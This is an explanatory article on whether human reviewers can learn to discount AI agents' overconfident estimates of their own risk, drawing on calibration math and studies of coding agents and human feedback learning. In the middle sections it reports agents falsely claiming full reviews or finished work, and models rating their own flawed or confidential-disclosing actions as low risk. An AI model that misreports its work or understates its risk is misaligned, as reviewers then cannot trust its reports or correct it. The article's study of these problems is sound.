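# Can people learn to discount an AI's optimistic estimates of its own risk?

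## What it means to discount an AI's estimate of its own risk

AI systems that write software, run servers or answer questions can also give a self-assessed risk estimate, which is the probability that their own action or answer will fail or cause harm. A reviewer reads that estimate and decides whether to accept the work, check it or block it. Because these estimates tend to be too low, a sensible reviewer would discount them by assuming the risk is higher than stated.

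Suppose an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, manages the servers of a large website. When an alert arrives one night, the agent traces the fault to one cluster of machines, proposes diverting all traffic away from it, and estimates the risk of failure at 2%. An engineer has a minute or two to approve or reject the plan.

Google's AI Operator is much like this agent. It investigates alerts in Google's live systems and selects a remedy, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. For critical operations, a human engineer has to accept the proposal before the agent can act. Google's rules also require agents to log their reasons for an action and their confidence level. The 2% is hypothetical, and Google does not base the decision on the agent's own figure. A separate control layer does a trial run of the change and its own safety checks.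 The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure software, predicts something closer to the imagined case in *The autonomous enterprise and the four pillars of platform control* (2026). It expects agents to prepare a risk report before a human reviews a deployment, and to give the reviewer "a simple risk score" with a recommendation on whether to go ahead.

### A biased estimate can still carry information

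How the engineer should interpret the 2% depends on the agent's record. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% risk of failure do fail. It has an optimistic bias if its estimates are systematically too favourable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in coding agents, some of which predicted 77% success and achieved 22%.

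A biased estimate can still be useful. If a thermometer always reads five degrees low, anyone who knows this can add five. But a thermometer stuck at the yearly average is useless for finding today's temperature, even though it has no bias over the year. It lacks discrimination, which for risk estimates means how well they separate cases that fail from cases that succeed, whatever their general level. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly picked failure received a higher stated risk than a randomly picked success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

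Discounting an AI's estimate of its own risk means treating the risk as higher than stated, by a learned or calculated amount. This can correct calibration but not discrimination, because making every estimate more pessimistic without changing their order separates the failures from the successes no better than before.

An experiment by Kaddour and colleagues shows that a prompt can lower a model's confidence without making its estimates better at separating successes from failures. They asked models to judge finished software patches, first with a plain request for a probability of success and then with an instruction to look for bugs before answering. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered confidence by nearly the same amount on working and failing patches (11 and 12 percentage points). Discrimination, which measures how well the estimates separate the two groups, stayed poor,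 at 0.58 before and 0.55 after. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect. A standard formula fitted to the outcomes cut the average gap between stated and observed success to 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt, but a forecaster who gave the model's overall success rate for every patch would also have a gap of about zero. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The bug hunt seems to have added new information here, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

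Most experiments measure confidence rather than risk. The two are complements, since a stated risk of 2% is a stated confidence of 98%. An agent that overstates its confidence by eight points therefore understates its risk by eight points, so a study of overconfidence is also a study of understated risk. There are two reasons to be careful when applying the results to risk. First, the experiments nearly always score whether an answer was correct, but failing and causing harm are different events. A change can fix the fault it was meant to fix and still break something else. Second, the risks that worry a reviewer correspond to confidence near 100%, where some experiments can't distinguish one level of risk from another. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed people an AI's confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, so risks of 1% and 4% would both appear as 100% confidence.

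### Three rules that fit the same record

The engineer now looks up the agent's history and finds that 10% of the past changes it rated at 2% risk failed. She should therefore read its current estimate of 2% as 10%. But the agent rates its next proposal at 10%, and she has no record of changes rated at that level, so she doesn't know how much to adjust the estimate.

She might reason that the agent's figures run eight points low, and add eight. She might reason that they are five times too small, and multiply by five. Or she might work in odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the true odds of failure were about 5.4 times the stated odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on that scale multiplying the odds by 5.4 is the same as adding about 1.7. All three rules fit the record exactly. They disagree nearly everywhere else:

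| Stated risk | Add 8 points | Multiply by 5 | Shift log-odds by 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 28% | 100% | 58% |
| 40% | 48% | 200% | 78% |

An engineer who halts any change with more than a 25% chance of failure would let the 10% proposal through under the additive rule but stop it under the other two. Learning to discount therefore means learning a rule for the whole scale, and learning one number at one level is only a small part of that.

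Multiplication and addition can also produce probabilities above 100%. Multiplying by five does so for stated risks above 20%, and adding eight points does so for stated risks above 92%. Addition also turns a one-in-a-thousand risk into one in twelve, so the agent could never report that something is really safe. Multiplication gives different answers depending on whether the reviewer applies it to risk or to confidence. In the same record, a stated confidence of 98% corresponded to an actual 90%, a factor of 0.918. Applying that factor to a stated confidence of 90% gives 83%, or a 17% risk, whereas multiplying the stated 10% risk by five gives 50%. The log-odds shift gives the same answer either way and always stays between 0% and 100%. It can't be applied to a stated 0% or 100%, which has no finite log-odds, so analysts usually replace such figures with something like 0.1% or 99.9% first.

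None of this proves that an AI's errors follow the log-odds rule. Only more of the record could do that.

### The log-odds formula

The shift is a special case of a formula with two adjustable numbers:

log-odds(perceived) = b + w × log-odds(stated)

"Stated" is the figure the AI gives, and "perceived" is what the reviewer takes it to mean. In *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, Zhang and Maloney (2012) found very similar distortions of probability in decision-making, perception and movement. Li and Steyvers draw on that work when they use the formula to describe how people read an AI's confidence.

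The number b, which Li and Steyvers call baseline trust, moves every reading up or down together. They estimate that people began their experiment with a b of about 0.6, so before any feedback people took a stated confidence of 50% to be worth about 65%, which is the opposite of discounting. The number w sets how much the reading changes when the stated figure changes. When w is 1, a step in the stated log-odds produces an equal step in the perceived log-odds. When w is below 1, the reader treats the AI's high and low figures as closer together than they are, and when it is above 1, as further apart. When w is 0, the stated figure makes no difference, and when it is negative, the reader takes high confidence as a bad sign.

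Li and Steyvers write the formula for confidence. Rewriting it for risk changes the sign of b but leaves w the same, so a reviewer who has become sceptical has a negative b for confidence and a positive b for risk. In risk terms, the engineer's log-odds rule has b = 1.7 and w = 1.

Her record fits any values of w and b that turn a stated 2% into 10%, so it doesn't establish that w is 1. A stated 10% would become 21% if w were 0.5 (and b −0.25), but 77% if w were 2 (and b 5.6). To determine both values, she needs outcomes at two or more levels of stated risk. If 30% of the changes rated at 10% had failed, then w would be about 0.8 and b about 0.9, and she could use the same line to correct any other stated figure, provided that the line holds there.

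Experience with human forecasters may not help the reviewer much. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people asked for probabilities tend to overestimate rare events and avoid figures close to 0 or 1. A reviewer used to colleagues who do this might lower a stated 2%, when this agent's record suggests raising it to 10%.

### Correct discounting, face value and ignoring the figure

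A reviewer can do well or badly with an optimistic estimate in quite different ways. Correct discounting means that the reviewer's b and w match the ones that the outcomes support. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, call the result "recalibrated" confidence: the probability that an adviser is right, given the confidence that he or she has stated. Their illustration is a student who needs help with an equation. Two classmates, Anna and Emma, both scored 70% on the last test. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve the equation and Emma says 70%. But after that test Anna had thought she got everything right, and Emma had guessed 60%. Take thirty points off Anna and add ten to Emma, and Emma is the better bet, at 80% to 60%. (This is the additive rule, which does no harm in the middle of the scale.)

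A student who simply asks Anna takes the figures at face value, which in the formula means b = 0 and w = 1. Ignoring the figures means w = 0, so every case gets the same reading whatever the AI says about it. Some of the people in the study by Li and Steyvers ended up very close to w = 0, with an average of 0.01, after facing an AI whose high confidence signalled error.

Suppose the agent proposes 100 changes, rates half of them at 2% risk and half at 10%, and the log-odds rule holds for it. Then 5 of the first fifty fail and 19 of the second fifty. The policy is to check any change with a real risk above 20%. A reviewer who discounts correctly accepts the first fifty, checks the second fifty, and lets 5 failures through. One who takes the figures at face value accepts everything and lets all 24 failures through, which is misuse, the acceptance of AI advice that is wrong. A reviewer who ignores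 the figures but knows the overall failure rate puts every change at 24% and checks all 100. If she blocks them instead of checking, she rejects 76 sound changes, which is called disuse because the advice she rejects is right. Her 24% estimate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her decide which changes to check. Real reviewers can also discount too little, for instance by reading 2% as 5% when the real risk is 10%.

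Psychologists already use the phrase "advice discounting" differently. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on how people use other people's opinions, defines it as giving advice too little weight against one's own existing view. In the typical experiment, a participant estimates something like the value of the coins in a jar, hears an adviser's estimate, and then answers again. If the adviser is as accurate as the participant, the advice deserves at least half the weight, but it usually gets less. This kind of discounting doesn't depend on the direction in which the adviser errs. Suppose two reviewers each give the agent's 2% estimate a quarter of the weight and their own hunch the rest. The reviewer whose hunch was 6% ends at 5%, which looks like a correction for optimism. The reviewer whose hunch was 1% ends at 1.25%, further from the true 10% than the agent was. Neither has learned anything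 about the agent, and researchers who record only how far people depart from an AI's advice can't distinguish this from a learned correction for its optimism.

Researchers disagree about how well reviewers learn from experience to correct an AI's estimate of its own risk. The most hopeful view is that people learn to correct for the bias themselves if they get outcome feedback, meaning they are told after each forecast what happened. Others think this works only when the bias is small. Still others hold that people keep taking stated confidence at face value even when they have had plenty of chances to learn otherwise. There is also evidence that seeing an AI's confidence changes how sure reviewers are of their own judgement. Some researchers would correct the estimate by formula before anyone sees it. Much of the disagreement is about how large the bias is and how many outcomes a reviewer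 gets to see.

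## How optimistic AI systems are about their own work

The size of the bias depends on which AI system gives the estimate, what job it is doing and when someone asks. The largest gaps come from coding agents on hard tasks, where stated and actual success rates have differed by more than 50 percentage points. Some of the newest models underestimate their own success, so a reviewer who discounted their estimates would make those estimates less accurate.

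### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues gave AI agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, with and without the bug-hunting instruction described earlier. The table shows by how many percentage points the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate.

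| Moment of asking | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| After 25% of the steps | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| After 50% | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| After 75% | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| Finished patch | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| Finished patch, after a bug hunt | +26 | +40 | +20 |

As mentioned earlier, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate for its finished patches and achieved 22%, a gap of 55 points. The gap was even larger for the estimates it made before starting the work, which averaged 99%.

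The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as the work went on, and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's were 10 points too low. But the agents hadn't worked out which attempts were going wrong. Their average confidence stayed within five points between attempts that later succeeded and those that failed.

The bug hunt reduced each model's gap by 13 to 15 points but roughly doubled the cost per task. It also lowered the share of failing patches that received a confidence of 70% or more from 72% to 45%, which is still high.

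The engineer in the earlier example had to shift her agent's log-odds by 1.7 to turn a stated risk of 2% into 10%. Correcting the average estimates for finished patches takes a shift of about 1.4 for Claude, 1.6 for GPT and 2.5 for Gemini, so her hypothetical agent is about as biased as Claude and GPT are at that stage. But Gemini's estimates before the work need a shift of 5.9, and Claude's at the three-quarter mark need a shift of −0.6, which means reading the risk as lower than stated.

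A second opinion from another company's model might not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates for GPT's patches than for Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism towards their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

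The tasks were hard, and the estimating agents could read the code but not run it. An agent that can test its own work may estimate more accurately. The sample is also small, with only 22 successes for Gemini.

### When a model rates an action it has just taken

The second agent in that experiment started fresh. Users of coding assistants are more likely to ask for an estimate in the same conversation in which the model did the work, and this can make the answer more favourable. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions from 0 to 10 for risk or correctness. In the baseline, each action appeared in a new conversation as the user's submission. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own earlier output. Self-attribution bias is the difference between the baseline ratings and the others.

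The effect was largest when a model rated work it had just produced, and it was larger for incorrect code than for correct code. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with a discrimination of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 was asked for the rating in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, subtracting a constant from every rating would not restore the lost discrimination. Discrimination also depends heavily on the tasks, since even 0.89 is far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches.

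In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a known security flaw when the patch was presented as its own work. The largest individual changes in ratings came from a simulated office in which Claude Opus 4 had disclosed confidential documents. It rated the risk of some of those disclosures 0 in the original conversation and 9 or 10 in a new one. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

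Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias was also weaker, and often absent, when the work really came from another model. When Khullar and colleagues presented ready-made essays as a model's own, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly than in the baseline, by up to 2.4 points. The ratings are not probabilities, so they can't show by how many percentage points a model overstates its confidence. They do suggest that a correction a reviewer has learned from estimates made in a fresh conversation may not work for estimates made in the conversation where the work was done. The experiment covered models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer ones may behave differently.

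Agents' written reports are also too favourable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of false claims as overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests but pushed its changes to the wrong place, then reported that it was done. A reviewer who reads only the summary would have no numerical estimate to discount.

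### How the question changes the answer

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured how far models' estimates lean towards good outcomes, without needing to know the outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop thinking of selling online, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the score is their sum minus 100. A model that gives a plan a 65% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure scores +10, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic.

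Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 to +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. All the models scored zero on a control set of scenarios that included the odds, so the inconsistency arises when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

However, this score measures something narrower than optimism: a positive score means that a model's answers lean towards whichever outcome the question names. A model that gives every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure scores zero, even if half the plans fail. The model with the score of +10 gives a risk of 45% when asked about failure, but its answer about success implies a risk of only 35%. GPT-5.4-mini is a real example, with average answers of about 57% for success and 56% for failure. The two ways of asking should give the same risk, but for many models they differ by ten points or more,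 so a reviewer may get a less optimistic figure by asking for the chance of failure. The scenarios are about other people's plans, though, so it is a guess that the same holds for a model's estimates of its own work.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which by their estimate removed about a third of its bias. They didn't test the warning on other models. The bug hunt in the coding experiment removed a similar share, between 27% and 41% of each model's gap. In both cases, readers would still have to correct for most of the bias themselves.

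### Models that are well calibrated or too cautious

Several results from models released later in 2026 look quite different. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then predict their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and often predicted about 80% even when they had done badly. GPT-5.6 Sol was also too optimistic, with several predictions in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The study was preliminary and measured predicted test scores rather than probabilities of success.

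Agents can also be too cautious about probabilities. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answered questions about changes in land use from satellite records. On questions they could answer by calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average confidence of 71% and was right 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's confidence was closer to its accuracy, at 90% and 94.5%. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly overconfident. It gave 90% or higher confidence in most of its runs and was right in 85% of those.

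Other evidence comes from tasks that are less like an agent's work. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on question answering, compared with 5 points for a human tester. This measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the errors were optimistic. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points. Of the models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated and Claude Fable 5 was about 6 points underconfident.

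Not every recent model has improved. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that Claude models were underconfident when identifying who wrote a text, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies answered questions that required a search for evidence, and they stated a confidence of 80% or more for 72% of their wrong answers.

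Part of the difference comes from how easy the tasks are. An agent that is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most six points on average, but it can be underconfident by much more. The coding agents solved about a quarter of their tasks, so they could be overconfident by up to about 75 points. The good results therefore show that some current systems don't overstate their chances on work they do well, but not whether the same systems would overstate them on work at which they usually fail.

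### Whether one correction would be enough

If the bias were constant, a reviewer could learn a single number and apply it everywhere. GPT-6.1 Sol's bias was nearly constant in *EarthRecord*. It was about 5 points underconfident both on questions it could answer by calculation and on harder questions that required it to read a map. Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident by 23 points on the first kind and 16 on the second.

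The shift can also be fairly stable for an overconfident model. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On one set of tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success was 13 points for GLM-5.2, the best model, and 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. A reviewer who learned the correction on the first set would have been nearly right on the second if she had learned it separately for each model.

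The gap between confidence and performance is much bigger on other tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 agent on five sets of tasks, with three ways of measuring its confidence. The agent was overconfident in every combination of task set and method, by an average of 24 to 66 points.

Such swings would occur if an agent's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. Suppose its estimated chance of success is always 80%. It is then 10 points too confident on tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time, 50 points too confident where it succeeds 30% of the time, and 10 points too cautious where it succeeds 90% of the time. Because the bias depends on the task, a reviewer can't know how much to subtract without some other way to judge how hard the task is.

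Some models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of guessing an author's age, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88% with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Confidence was more useful for identifying which model had answered than for judging whether the answer was right. Agents may have more information for judging their own work than for guessing an author's age. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined small agents doing simulated household chores. Early in a task, their confidence separated chores they usually managed from chores they usually failed, with a discrimination score of about 0.83. The score was only 0.46 to 0.61, which is close to guessing, for separating successful from failed attempts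 at the *same* chore.

The model matters more than the subject. Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35% of the variation in their scores to the model, 24% to the particular scenario and about 4% to the broad subject area, such as health or business. But a reviewer can't rely on one number for each model, because a model's calibration can vary by task. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfectly calibrated when judging portraits but clearly too optimistic about the programs it had rebuilt.

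A correction learned on one model can be wrong for its replacement. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) that successive Claude models were less overconfident about coding problems they had not yet attempted, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend. On the rebuilt programs, a reviewer who had learned to take 20 points off Claude Opus 4.8's predicted scores, and kept doing so with Opus 5, would typically have ended up more than 30 points too low. Part of the difference between the two models may come from how Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for the predictions, since Opus 4.8 predicted its score as it finished the work and Opus 5 did so in a separate turn afterwards.

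## The view that people learn the correction from experience

Since no single correction fits every model and task, reviewers would have to learn each one from results. Li and Steyvers found that people can do this quickly when conditions are favourable. In their experiment, published in March 2026, people at first trusted an overconfident AI too much, but within 50 rounds they learned to reject most of its wrong answers.

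### Fifty rounds of feedback

The experiment had 200 participants. On each trial, an AI compared numbers of dots and stated how confident it was in its answer. The participant predicted whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Unknown to the participants, the numbers of dots were identical, so the confidence figure was the only useful information.

Each participant worked with one of four AIs. One was overconfident, one was underconfident, and one was a standard AI included for comparison. The fourth had its confidence reversed, so a high figure suggested a wrong answer. All four were right on exactly half the trials, so a participant who accepted every answer or rejected every answer would score 50%.

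With the overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. If half the answers were right both early and late in the session, these figures imply that participants also accepted more of the right answers, about 72% at the start and 93% at the end. They had learned which confidence figures to believe, because if they had merely trusted the AI less across the board, they would have accepted fewer right answers too.

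### How an error changes the next reading

To explain the improvement, Li and Steyvers combine the log-odds formula with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists devised in the 1970s to describe how animals learn that one event signals another. In their model, the participant uses the current values of b and w to turn the AI's stated confidence into a perceived confidence. The prediction error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the perceived confidence. The change in b is this error multiplied by a learning rate. The change in w is calculated the same way, except that the usual form of such a rule also multiplies the error by the stated log-odds, so w responds most to stated confidences far from 50%. Right and wrong answers have separate learning rates for b and w, which makes four rates in all.

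A participant might start with a b of 0.62 and a w of 0.5, close to the averages for people who faced the overconfident AI. The AI states 90% confidence, which is 2.2 in log-odds. The participant's perceived log-odds are 0.62 + 0.5 × 2.2, or about 1.72, so she treats the 90% as 85%.

The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.85 = −0.85. After wrong answers, the average learning rate in this condition was 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. So b falls by 0.39, to 0.23, and w falls slightly, to 0.41. The next time the AI states 90%, she treats it as 75%.

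Suppose the AI states 90% again and this time is right. The prediction error is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. After right answers the average rates were 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w, so b recovers only a little, to 0.30, while w jumps to 0.70. The table shows her reading of five figures at each stage. Its last column uses the average values after all 50 trials, which were −1.9 for b and about 2.8 for w.

| Stated confidence | At the start | After the confident error | After the confident success | After 50 trials |
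|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 56% | 57% | 13% |
| 60% | 69% | 60% | 64% | 32% |
| 70% | 74% | 64% | 71% | 62% |
| 80% | 79% | 69% | 78% | 88% |
| 90% | 85% | 75% | 86% | 99% |

The error lowered all her readings by nine or ten points, including those of figures the AI hadn't yet stated. The success then restored her trust in a stated 90% but barely raised it for a stated 50%. Over many repetitions, her readings of low figures fall while her readings of high figures stay high, which is why b fell and w rose over the session.

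The learning rates depended on which AI people faced. With the underconfident AI, b changed more after right answers (a rate of 0.51, against 0.14 after wrong ones) and w changed more after wrong answers (0.49 against 0.04), the opposite of the pattern above. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias, such as unexpected successes from an underconfident AI or confident failures from an overconfident one. But nobody could have known on the first trial which kind of AI they were facing, so the rates may summarise how learning went in each group rather than a strategy that people brought with them.

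### How close people came to the right correction

An accept-or-reject decision depends on the stated confidence at which the participant thinks the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. This is where b + w × log-odds(stated) equals zero. With the final averages, the log-odds there are 1.9 ÷ 2.8, or 0.68, which is a stated confidence of about 66%. At the start it was around 22%, so participants were inclined to accept nearly anything.

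The overconfident AI's answers were equally likely to be right or wrong when it stated a confidence of about 73% to 75%. Participants had so far covered around 44 of the 52 points between where they started and where they should have ended. A typical participant would still have accepted answers given with 70% confidence, which were more likely to be wrong than right.

This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and the average of the individual participants' even-odds points may differ. The same calculation gives a sensible result for the standard AI, where b ended at 0.27 and w again ended near 2.8. It puts the even-odds point at 48%, close to the 50% expected for an AI with no bias.

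The standard condition also helps separate two kinds of learning. Since w rose to nearly the same level with both AIs, its rise can't be a response to overconfidence. It rose because people learned to treat high and low figures as very different, which helped them in both conditions. The correction for overconfidence is in b, which ended 2.2 lower with the overconfident AI than with the standard one.

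After 50 trials with an overconfident AI, participants on average read a stated 90% as 99% (last column of the table). They therefore treated a stated risk of 10% as a risk of about 1%, which is the reverse of discounting. The steep slope may partly reflect how people make choices, since someone who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right has good reason to accept it every time rather than six times in ten. Participants also had no reason to get the top of the scale right, because they only had to decide whether an answer was more likely right than wrong, and a real chance of 85% leads to the same decision as 99%.

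The engineer with the server agent, by contrast, already believes that most proposals will work, and she needs to know whether a stated 2% risk is really 2%, 10% or 25%. Li and Steyvers show that people can learn where to draw a line in the middle of an AI's confidence scale. Concluding that they would also learn the right correction near the end of the scale requires a further assumption.

### When high confidence meant a wrong answer

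People found the reversed AI much harder. Their accuracy began at 42%, below chance, because following the AI's confidence led them to wrong predictions. Accuracy later rose to 69%, and the average w fell from 0.59 to −1.2, so as a group they had learned that high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

The average combines two very different groups. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of these participants as non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. Non-learners are the people described earlier whose w ended near zero, so they ignored the AI's confidence. Their accuracy should be about 50%, since the AI was right half the time. If it was, the others must have averaged roughly 84%, almost as high as the people who faced the overconfident AI.

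The two groups had similar learning rates for b, so non-learners did adjust their general level of trust. They differed in how fast they revised w, mainly after wrong answers, when the learners' rate was 0.50 and the non-learners' was 0.015. After right answers, the rates were 0.14 and 0.04. Li and Steyvers attribute this difference to a strong initial expectation that confidence goes with accuracy, which some people never gave up. But the difference is partly true by definition, because a person whose w hardly changed will have a low estimated rate for changing it.

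Reversed confidence also occurs in actual models. As mentioned earlier, several were more confident when they were wrong about an author's age than when they were right. If people respond to such a model as they did in this experiment, a large minority of reviewers will get no use out of its figures, even with immediate feedback on every answer.

### Other experiments with feedback

The result seems to rest on a single experiment so far. MathPsych's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), part of a mathematical psychology conference programme, lists a July 2026 talk on it, but the abstract describes the same 200 participants. Other recent experiments studied whether people learn how often an AI is right, which is a slightly different question.

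Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with conversations instead of confidence figures. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of these with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time if it was always wrong and 38% of the time if it was always right.

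Two of their findings fit the error-driven model well. Trust started high, much as Li and Steyvers's participants began with a positive b, and fell when the assistant made mistakes. A good record also raised trust in a bare hint ("the correct answer is A") about as much as in an assistant that could argue for its answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning how reliable a signal was, whatever form it took, which is the kind of learning the model describes.

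The learning was coarse, however. In the first experiment, with 123 participants, an assistant with a perfect record changed people's confidence more than one that had been right half the time. But the difference between the half-right assistant and one that was always wrong could have been chance (p = 0.17), and participants had only four outcomes to learn from. Learned trust also did not protect people from the next mistake. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it shifted people's confidence by 46 points, compared with 45 points across true and false answers together. These participants had learned how reliable the assistant was on average, and it did not state a confidence level that could have warned them that this case might be an exception.

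*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measures more precisely how fast people learn. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on ten grammar problems, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each answer, participants saw whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be right.

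Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayesian updating, which treats an initial belief as if it came from earlier observations. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. One wrong answer makes it seven out of eleven, so her estimate should fall to 64%. On average, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would be a drop to 67%.

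Slow updating matters when people see few outcomes. After seeing the AI answer three of ten grammar problems correctly, a perfect Bayesian who started with an estimate of 70% would estimate 50%, still 20 points above the AI's real accuracy. Someone who updated half as much would estimate 60%. Fifty trials on one task, as in the dot experiment, give people far more time to catch up.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates three to four points higher, although the AI's accuracy on grammar does not predict its accuracy on pictures. This habit is a problem with AI agents, whose bias can change with the task. A reviewer who learned to distrust an agent's estimates on difficult software repairs might also discount its estimates on routine changes, where they could be accurate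 or even too cautious.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. The rest moved by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. The half-speed average therefore reflects occasional, nearly full corrections rather than many small ones. People were more likely to change an estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. A confident failure is such an outcome, and it also lowered b the most in Li and Steyvers's model.

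As Biswas and colleagues point out, an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a person learned nothing. They may have become slightly more doubtful without bothering to lower the estimate from 70 to 68, or they may prefer round numbers. The 95% figure also makes people look better at learning than they were, because it leaves out every occasion on which they should have changed their estimate and didn't. Still, a reviewer who seems unresponsive to an agent's failures for some time may correct sharply after a surprising one.

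Learning can also stop well short of the best policy. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 students predicted in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, and were paid for each correct prediction. They could leave any prediction to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They knew this figure in advance and had answered test questions about it. Intuitive guesses would be right only about half the time, but the students used the algorithm for only 25% of decisions in the first five rounds. With feedback after every round, this rose to 51% in the last five.

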